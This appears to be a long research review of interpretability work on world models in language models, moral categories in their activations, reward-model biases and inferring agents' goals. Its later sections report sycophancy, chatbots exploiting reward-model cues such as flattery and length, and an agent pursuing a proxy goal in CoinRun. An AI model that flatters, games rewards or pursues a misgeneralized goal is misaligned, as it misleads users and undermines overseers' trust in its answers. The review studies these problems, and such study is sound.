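In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of people and events, from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models. They measured success by *R²*, the share of variation that the predictions account for:

*R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)*

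The probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 for the coordinates of places and 0.79 to 0.84 for the years historical figures died, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is the score for always guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations the basic ingredients of a world model.

Li and colleagues doubt that these maps meet the "learned" condition, because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map. To measure how much these counts contain, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probes on the same 39,585 places and 37,539 people using static word vectors. These give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur near. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an *R²* of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries,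 which distinguish places that share a name, reached about 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death on the items they cover.

Llama-2 still did better on places, with half of its predictions within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the Wikipedia vectors. But a high *R²* for coordinates doesn't require information about where places are within a country. Guessing the average location of each place's country scores about 0.96, which is higher than Llama-2's score. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data, every representation predicted that continent's coordinates less accurately than guessing its average location would have.

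*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that word counts contain a map because two dates or places occur together with a frequency that depends largely on the distance between them. The paper proves that simple word vectors trained on such statistics will arrange months in a circle and years along a curve, and that a linear probe can then recover the coordinates. The circle of months largely survived even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the time of year also affects how often many other words appear. The map in a language model therefore does track geography, through how people write about places. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes recovered coordinates more accurately after researchers had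 tuned the models on descriptions of locations.

### A network that predicts orbits

Planets allow a stricter test because we know both their true state and the law that governs it. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict its position. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, *F = Gm₁m₂/r²*. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict positions would learn Newton's law.

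They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the bodies at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens of training data. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), and each bin was a separate token. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems its *R²* was above 0.9999. A high score is easy to get when planets move little between observations, but the network's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

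Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict force, meaning that they continued its training on a small set of examples with a new output. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. They ran the search on five random samples of predictions:

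| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m₂*) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m₁*)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m₁*) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m₂*))) |

Three of these formulas do not include the distance *r*. The researchers ran the same procedure on a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law from all five samples. So the examples and the formula search would have found the law if the model's predictions had followed it.

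Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The results are strong evidence that its force predictions follow no simple law, but weaker evidence that it contains several laws, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and a formula search can return almost anything when no short formula fits.

### Testing a model by how it adapts

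Force is only one quantity, and a model might fail on it for reasons specific to force. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test of a model's inductive bias, the tendency every learner has to favour some patterns over others when a few examples fit many. After training on a small dataset, a model that organises its inputs by their true state should give the same answer for any two inputs in the same state. Over many such datasets, it should also often give different answers for inputs in different states.

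Let *φ(x)* be the true state behind input *x*, and let *m_D(x)* be the model's answer after fine-tuning on a small dataset *D*. The test draws many datasets and many pairs of inputs and computes two scores:

*R-IB = P[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]*

*D-IB = 1 − P[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]*

R-IB measures whether the model gives the same answer for inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers for inputs in different states. A model that gives the same answer to everything has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0.

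Suppose an agent starts at position 1 on a line with three positions, and each input is a list of its moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both take the agent to position 2. For each dataset, we give every position a random label, 0 or 1. The table shows three models' answers when positions 1, 2 and 3 have the labels 0, 1 and 0. The scores are averages over all eight ways to label the positions, using the four inputs in the table.

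| How the model groups inputs | Stay (position 1) | Right (2) | Right, right, left (2) | Right, right (3) | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By true position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Treats position 3 as position 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Treats "right, right, left" as position 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Even the first model has a D-IB of only 0.5, because two positions get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that a perfect score is 1.

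One advantage of the test over a probe is that it depends only on whether two inputs share a state, so it doesn't matter whether researchers describe an Othello board as "black and white" or as "mine and yours". The test's weakness is that someone still has to propose the set of states.

For planets, the state consists of continuous quantities, so Vafa and colleagues used a version of their test that measures how similar the answers are. They fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

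### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also ran the test on networks trained on lists of Othello moves. The transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves made the network less likely to distinguish different boards.

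The trained network tended to group boards by their legal next moves. For pairs of different boards, its D-IB was 0.625 when the legal moves differed and 0.458 when they were the same. Four other kinds of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to draw the whole board, it often placed discs wrongly, but the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the real board.

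Such a coarse category can be enough for a network trained to predict the next move. Suppose the players choose at random among *k* legal moves. The best possible prediction gives each legal move a probability of 1/*k* and every other move a probability of 0. Two boards with the same legal moves have the same best prediction, so telling them apart doesn't improve the network's prediction of that move. The same is true for an agent moving along a line of five positions. The agent can go left, stay or go right from any of the three middle positions, so a network can treat them alike and still make the best possible prediction of the next move.

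The finer distinction matters later. After two steps right, an agent that started at position 2 can still go right, but one that started at position 3 has reached the end. To predict moves far into a sequence, a network must therefore be able to recover the exact position. A transformer can access the whole list of moves at every step, so it doesn't have to organise its current activation around that position.

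A model that groups boards by their legal moves may still represent the full board. In earlier experiments, editing an Othello network's internal board changed its moves as the rules require. In Vafa and colleagues' own experiments, the pretrained transformer learned to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. The adaptation test measures which grouping a model relies on when it has few examples, and a model can hold more detailed information than that grouping uses.

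A network trained on taxi rides through Manhattan can encode the locations of real intersections even when its routes imply streets that don't exist. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from such a network's routes, found many impossible streets, and concluded that it had not learned the real map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network's activations and could identify 99.6% of the intersections from them with at least 90% accuracy. A linear probe on the activation directions for these intersections predicted latitude and longitude with an *R²* of 0.988, compared with about 0.53 for a random network. In 200 test cases, they replaced the direction for the taxi's current intersection with that of another. The network then chose the right move from the new location 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random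 intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal moves to interference. The directions for about 4,500 intersections share a small space, so when the signal for the taxi's true location is weak, the direction for a wrong intersection can become the most active. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. They also found that intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions, so a move that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the true one too. During training, the network seems to have grouped intersections by legal moves first and distinguished them individually later. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports that, among networks that navigate small grids, one developed readable coordinates while another grouped places by the available moves.

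### Was the orbit network's map good enough?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the orbit network's failure. Each of the network's 7,000 bins began training as an unrelated random vector, so the vectors did not initially encode that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues searched the released network's token vectors for a direction that matched the true coordinate, and the best *R²* was about 0.86. A circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds, with the right overall layout but little detail within each quarter. Applying Newton's law requires the distance between two bodies, which is hard to compute from such a map.

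They measured the effect of the bins in a simpler task, predicting points on a wave. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the error of the internal map followed

*1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15*

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Using fewer bins gives a better map but makes the positions less precise.

The other solution is to give the network the coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to small errors that build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better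 predictions than bins at every dataset size they tested. These experiments used a simpler dataset than the original, with one planet, a fixed sun and a single time interval.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the test instead. They replicated the orbit study and trained a linear probe for force on the network's activations without changing its weights. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict force, the correlation fell to 0.05. The star's mass was the same in every fine-tuning example, and the fine-tuned network had lost much of its information about speed and distance. On this account, the nonsensical laws describe the network after fine-tuning had altered it.

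This weakens the claim that the original network had no information about force, but it doesn't overturn the result about adaptation. Vafa and colleagues were testing how the network adapts to a new task from a few examples, and a network that loses useful physics while adapting does badly on that test. A correlation of 0.91 also leaves about 17% of the variation in force unexplained. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found that being able to read physical quantities from a network doesn't automatically mean it predicts better. Training a similar orbit network to output angular momentum as well as positions improved the orbits it generated, but more accurate values for a physical quantity did not always mean better long-run motion.

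### Kepler or Newton?

Even with continuous coordinates and noisy training, Liu and colleagues' network did not favour Newton's scheme when it could use a long history of positions. They then varied the length of that history. Newton's law says how the current position *r(t)* changes the motion, so two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one:

*r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a(t)*

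Here *a(t)* is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees 100 positions has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to all of them and continue along it. Liu and colleagues probed for both sets of quantities:

| Positions the network could use | *R²* for the shape and orientation of the ellipse | *R²* for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
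| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. These are only probe results, so the networks may not use the probed quantities to calculate the next position. The second-best scores are also fairly high, which is unsurprising. With the sun's mass fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine its whole ellipse, and its position alone determines the force per unit of its mass.

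Both schemes match the world, since planets in these simulations follow ellipses and a force pulls them towards the sun. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a researcher could choose either the ellipse or the force as the simplified description *φ(w)* and find a world model. So a successful probe for one scheme doesn't show that the network lacks the other, and whether a network has "the" correct model of an orbit depends on what the model is for.

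The network with the longer history made more accurate long-range predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two, so predictive accuracy alone would not favour Newton here. The two methods respond differently when something disturbs the orbit. Suppose a planet circles its star at distance 1 and speed 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is also 1. If a brief push raises its speed to 1.1, it moves onto an ellipse that reaches 1.53 from the star. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions will mix points from the old and new orbits. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions will be right again once both come after the push. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they compared the two networks' predictions on undisturbed orbits.

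## Do a model's moral categories track what people judge moral?

To check a moral category, researchers first have to choose what to compare it with. They can look up a simulated planet's position, but no program computes whether an act is wrong.

### What a moral category could be checked against

Researchers could compare a model's moral categories with the judgments of particular people, such as a panel of annotators, or with a stated standard, such as a company's rules for its chatbot or a psychological theory's list of moral concerns. They could also use the moral facts, if there are any, but nobody has a way to measure these independently of what people think. The choice matters because the standards can conflict. Many people once accepted slavery, and if it is a moral fact that slavery was always wrong, a model that matched their judgments would have been wrong too.

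The experiments below test models against people's judgments and stated standards, often together. Researchers typically take a list of moral concerns, write examples of each, and have people check the examples. Such a test can't distinguish a model that tracks what is wrong from one that tracks what these people call wrong.

People also disagree about what is immoral. Suppose 60% of a population would call a remark immoral and the other 40% would call it merely rude. The majority of a randomly chosen panel of five will call it merely rude 32% of the time, so whether a model's answer is counted as correct depends partly on who was on the panel.

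Researchers usually drop contested cases. For example, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses only Reddit posts to which annotators had given a single label with high confidence. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the cases that would show where a category's boundary lies. A high score on the remaining cases is therefore weak evidence that the model's boundary matches people's.

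### Moral content, any norm, or the word "morally"

Language models tend to complete "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with a verdict such as "justified" or "wrong". Researchers can find components inside the model that change this verdict, but that doesn't establish that the components are specifically moral. A component could be responding to the moral subject matter, the request to judge someone's conduct, or the word "morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, designed a study to distinguish these possibilities.

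They used 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They examined each model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. They started with 73 pairs of moral prompts, each with a better and a worse version of an act, and 32 control pairs about neutral matters such as the weather. Using activation patching, they copied one head's output from the better version into the worse one and measured how much the verdict changed. The verdict is the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative words, such as "wrong".

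A naive reading of the results would have found moral heads almost everywhere. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on the controls. But the average effect of all heads was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs. When Liga and colleagues replaced the controls with pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", that ratio fell to 1.03. They therefore divided each head's effect by the total for the pair:

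*share of head h on pair i = |effect of h on i| / (sum of |effects| of all heads on i)*

If three heads have effects of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 on one pair and effects a tenth as large on another, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for both pairs. The study then focused on the ten heads in each model with the largest difference between moral and control pairs.

To test these heads, the researchers wrote new pairs, and five annotators rated 242 of them without knowing what each was meant to show. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which version was better (0.977, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on which kind of standard was at stake (0.738). The researchers dropped 15 pairs, in which a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one, and kept 227:

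| Standard | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

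Each phrase appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is" alone. Two short sentences came first, one calling something good and one calling something bad, so that the model would give a verdict even without the word "morally". If the heads respond to moral content, they should have a larger share on the moral pairs than on pairs about the other four norms. If they respond to norms in general, the shares should be equal. If they respond to the word "morally", they should matter little without it. The researchers wrote down these predictions before running any model on the new pairs.

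The heads' share was about the same on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. Pooled over the 14 models, the ratio of the moral share to the other was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Without the word, the heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they weren't just detecting the word. One variant, which kept the word but dropped the two introductory sentences, leaned slightly towards moral content. Its ratio was 1.12, which is within the range of 0.8 to 1.25 where the researchers had decided in advance that differences were too small to matter.

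The models also rely on these heads. When the prompt contained the word, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages removed 23% of the models' preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. The effect was larger on 400 scenarios the researchers hadn't written, taken from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. There, the same edit removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

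These heads may respond to something even broader than "any norm". In a follow-up, the researchers wrote phrases about good or bad things happening to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is at issue. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these phrases as on those about norms. Their category seems closer to "good or bad for someone, or done well or badly" than to "right or wrong". The result may also depend on how the models give their verdicts. When they had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", the ten heads mattered more than every random set in only about half of the models.

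### Features that follow a word

Liga and colleagues also looked at features from 14 sparse autoencoders. They selected features that responded differently to moral and neutral pairs, then swapped the last words of the prompts in the smallest Llama model. The prompts that result are conflict cases, with moral content but no moral word or the reverse:

| Content of the prompt | Last word | Average activation of the selected features |
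|---|---|---|
| Moral | morally | 0.150 |
| Moral | typically | 0.007 |
| Neutral | a neutral word | 0.001 |
| Neutral | morally | 0.096 |

The features respond mostly to the word "morally". On the new pairs, descriptive phrases about topics such as harvests activated the selected features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did, as long as "morally" came last. "Ethically" activated them about four-fifths as strongly as "morally", and "socially" about half as strongly. "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence had hardly any effect.

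This result depends partly on the autoencoders, which could have missed a feature for moral content. They reconstructed each prompt fairly well but captured very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair. Still, a researcher who had tested only prompts ending in "is morally" could easily have labelled these features "moral judgment".

### Information about which standard applies

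The models distinguish moral matters from other kinds. The researchers gave them five completed examples, then each phrase followed by "is a matter of". Among words for the five standards, the most probable one matched the annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

This information has a small effect on the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues estimated which direction in the activations makes moral words more likely, then removed it or replaced it with the direction for another standard. This weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models, and had a smaller effect or none on other pairs. The output of the ten heads also contains this information. A classifier identified the standard from it in 83% of cases, but did equally well on the output of ten random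 heads.

The most careful comparison used 23 "twins", pairs that differ only in who bears the consequence. For example, one twin is about driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and the other is about not fastening your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting topics such as car safety. Removing certain neurons in four Llama models had weakened moral verdicts by 5% to 9% and hardly affected other verdicts. On the twins, however, removing them weakened both verdicts about equally. These neurons therefore seem to respond to the kind of harm involved, regardless of who suffers it.

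These models have a category that matches what the annotators called moral quite well on clear cases, but they make little use of it when they judge an act. The phrases were short, the largest model had 14 billion parameters, and all the models completed raw text instead of answering in a conversation, so the finding may not hold for a large chatbot reasoning about a long dilemma.

### Directions for care, fairness and loyalty

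Two other studies reach a more positive conclusion about moral structure in language models. Both start from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later.

Yu and colleagues studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 short scenarios for each of the first five foundations and another 200 about breaches of social convention as a control. They computed a direction for each foundation at every layer by subtracting averages, then tested whether, for example, Reddit posts that people labelled "care" scored higher along the care direction than the social-convention baseline.

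In all seven base models (those with no further training to follow instructions), all five directions separated the posts, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. These separations are modest, even though the researchers report each direction at the layer where it worked best. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, 0.71 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.7.

Steering gave cleaner results. Adding more of a moral foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation on a psychological questionnaire almost linearly in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, though the researchers had again chosen the layer by how well steering worked there. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology in ways that fit known links between moral concerns and politics in people, so adding the "loyalty" direction changes more than loyalty. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared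 internal structure.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how such directions relate to one another. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations on three small models from the OLMo family. Each probe learned to distinguish 32 moral sentences from neutral sentences matched to them in length, structure and topic. Identical directions would mean that the models had a single category for morality, while directions at right angles would mean that they represented the foundations as unrelated.

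The result was in between, with an average cosine of about 0.26. Six probes trained the same way on non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, averaged only 0.013. At the start of training, when the network's weights were random, the moral probes performed at chance and their average cosine was 0.06. The moral directions therefore share something the model learned, which the method alone doesn't explain.

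What they share could be emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are more upsetting than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson raises this possibility but doesn't test it. Experiments by Liga and colleagues suggest it could also be a general sense of good and bad. They found that the direction separating better from worse acts was similar when computed from moral pairs and from pairs about other norms, with a cosine between 0.72 and 0.94. Adding this direction changed every kind of verdict. Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral probes didn't cover prudence or manners, so they couldn't rule out a general sense of good and bad.

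A further test raises doubts about how specific these directions are to their foundations. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions from 30 vignettes that other researchers had written and tested on people. The two versions of each direction had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21, which is above chance and which Reblitz-Richardson counts as support. But different foundations within the original dataset had an average cosine of 0.41 when computed by the same method, so "care" was more similar to other foundations in the same dataset than to "care" in the other dataset. Five vignettes per foundation give a noisy estimate, which may explain part of this. The rest would be the problem Klein found with service and food, that a direction depends on the texts used to find it.

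Both studies of moral foundations found that models can distinguish the foundations, and that this ability comes from ordinary training on text. They agree less on how the foundations are organised. The theory separates care and fairness, which protect individuals, from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together. Yu and colleagues found the expected link between the second group and conservatism when they steered the models. Reblitz-Richardson found no such grouping in the directions, where care was most often closest to sanctity. That test was too weak to settle this, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the *p*-value could not fall below 0.10.

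The steering results don't contradict the small effects that Liga and colleagues found, because the experiments measure different things. Yu and colleagues showed that adding a direction can change a model's answers to questions about moral concerns. Liga and colleagues found that removing one barely changes verdicts on particular acts. When they instead added the difference between moral and other normative phrases, the models became more likely to call a matter moral, but their verdicts on moral pairs did not change in any special way.

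Cue words can also mislead a study of moral reasoning. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three models about the same acts in terms of either a social rule or outcomes. One direction separated the two kinds of question, and another separated acceptable from unacceptable acts. The probe for the kind of question was 100% accurate on the benchmark questions but 59% accurate on 32 newly worded ones, where a simple keyword search was 75% accurate. The probe's direction affected the model's answers more than twice as strongly as two random directions did, but much of what it tracks may be wording.

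### The learned category "good answer"

Companies that train chatbots often use a broader category than "moral". A reward model is a language model trained to give a response a score, or reward, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The training data consist of pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict these choices:

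*probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))*

A lead of 2 points therefore predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. The standard is again the judgment of particular people, and most people don't write down why they prefer a response.

A reward model is convenient to study because its main category, "good answer", is already a direction. The reward is *r = w · h + b*, where *h* is the final activation and *w* is the direction fixed by training. Researchers don't need a probe to find *w*, but they still have to work out what it tracks. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared *w* with directions for six concepts in Skywork, a widely used reward model. "Agreement" had the highest cosine with *w* (0.34), followed by "verbosity" (0.32) and "helpfulness" (0.29). Adding each direction to the activations raised the reward.

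This is only weak evidence that the model rewards flattery and padding. "Confidence" and "hedging", which are near opposites, also raised the reward by similar amounts, so the six directions probably share something that their names don't describe. The increases were all close to 2.9 times the cosine, about what the formula for *r* would predict, so the steering experiment added little information beyond the cosines. When Nadaf gave the model actual sycophantic answers, it scored them much lower than the alternatives, although this test used only two pairs.

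Another approach is to build the reward from features that people can inspect. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse-autoencoder features, so anyone can look up exactly how much each feature contributed. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", which is GPT-4o's guess based on passages that activate the feature. Those passages include a warning about sharing sensitive information, but also the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."

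With thousands of features, researchers need a way to choose which to read. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, ranked them by how differently they respond to preferred and rejected answers:

*s = (total activation on preferred − total on rejected) / (sum of both totals + a constant)*

GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety. In a check on 500 features, its ratings exactly matched people's more than 80% of the time. The rating step is necessary because a feature can separate the two groups for reasons unrelated to safety.

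*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and Jameson, 2026) gives an example of such a reason. Some of the paper's features clearly separated good from bad mathematical reasoning, but they mostly tracked whether a solution was finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. The presence of a box, the solution's length and whether its reasoning section was properly closed were enough to tell good from bad with an AUC of 0.70.

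In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of unwanted cues on five reward models, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark. They changed one property of an answer at a time, then tried to correct each bias by removing the cue's direction from the final activation.

| Cue | Effect on the reward models | Result of removing a direction |
|---|---|---|
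| Length | An older model favoured long answers, and several newer ones marked them down | Smaller bias |
| Hedging ("I'm not entirely sure") | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained it | Smaller bias in all five |
| Position in a list of options | Differences of 2% to 28% between positions | Smaller bias in three models |
| Agreement with a user's wrong answer | The models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time | No gain without other losses |

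The last row counts only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. The models could therefore identify the right answer but still scored a wrong one higher because the user had proposed it. Fein and colleagues couldn't remove this preference without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Removing the directions for length, hedging and position lowered average benchmark accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The reward models also tended to reward or penalise the writing style of particular language models, though the effect was mostly weak.

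Correcting one cue may also affect others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a finding by Beigi and colleagues that flattery and excessive length occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's activations. A detector trained to identify one also identified the other, and a chatbot trained to exploit only one also did more of the other.

It isn't always clear that such a cue is a fault. Part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real quality, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Fein and colleagues asked a language model to pad a correct solution to a school mathematics problem, so the extra words in their test clearly added nothing. But people disagree about how much detail improves an answer to an open question about someone's health or career, so researchers have no agreed standard for deciding how much of the reward for length is a mistake.

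## Can a system's own goals be identified from its behaviour and internals?

Unlike a reward model, which only scores answers, a chatbot or game-playing agent acts, so we can also ask which outcomes it acts to bring about. A company could find a direction in its chatbot's activations that clearly represents honesty and still not know whether the chatbot aims to be honest.

### Representing a value and pursuing it

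A fraud investigator and a fraudster both need a good concept of fraud, so finding that concept in a system does not identify the system's goals. Chalmers therefore separates concepts from propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the complete proposition does not identify the attitude. A system that represents a war may believe that one has started, have war as its goal, or be working out what would follow if one broke out.

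Probes don't easily close this gap, because researchers would already have to know what the system is pursuing to label the training examples by goal. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature that researchers labelled "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters its user. Chalmers points out that the model may have flattery as a goal, but that a system can also be sycophantic without having the concept. Similarly, the moral directions described in the previous section show that a model distinguishes care from fairness, but it could do so without aiming at either.

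Philosophers usually connect goals to action. In Chalmers's rough version, a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This makes behaviour the natural place to look for goals, but the definition can't distinguish between two goals that would lead to the same behaviour.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent trying to go right would earn the same reward as one trying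 to get the coin.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but it appears to pursue a different goal from the one training rewarded.

This can be hard to see from the number of coins collected, because an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate is hardly any evidence that it was trying to get the coin.

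The problem was easy to fix once someone had thought of the rival goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

Sometimes training doesn't make clear which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, although its training had favoured neither colour nor shape.

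### Looking inside the agent

The agent may have run past the coin because its goal was to go right, or because its goal was to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues could investigate this by examining the agent's internals because it had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates guide the actor during training, so if any component shows what such an agent values, it is most likely the critic.

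Across 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the agent was able to pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent carried on to the right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led to the wrong prediction of its behaviour.

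Some later researchers have built agents that are easier to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses decision trees, whose rules a person can inspect directly, in a similar test where the goal square stays in the top right corner during training and moves at test time. The study reports a policy that solved the randomised versions and was still readable. This makes probes unnecessary, but it only works for agents simple enough to be written as a tree.

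*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. Probes of the model's activations recovered a coarse map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and several of the agent's planned moves. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map.

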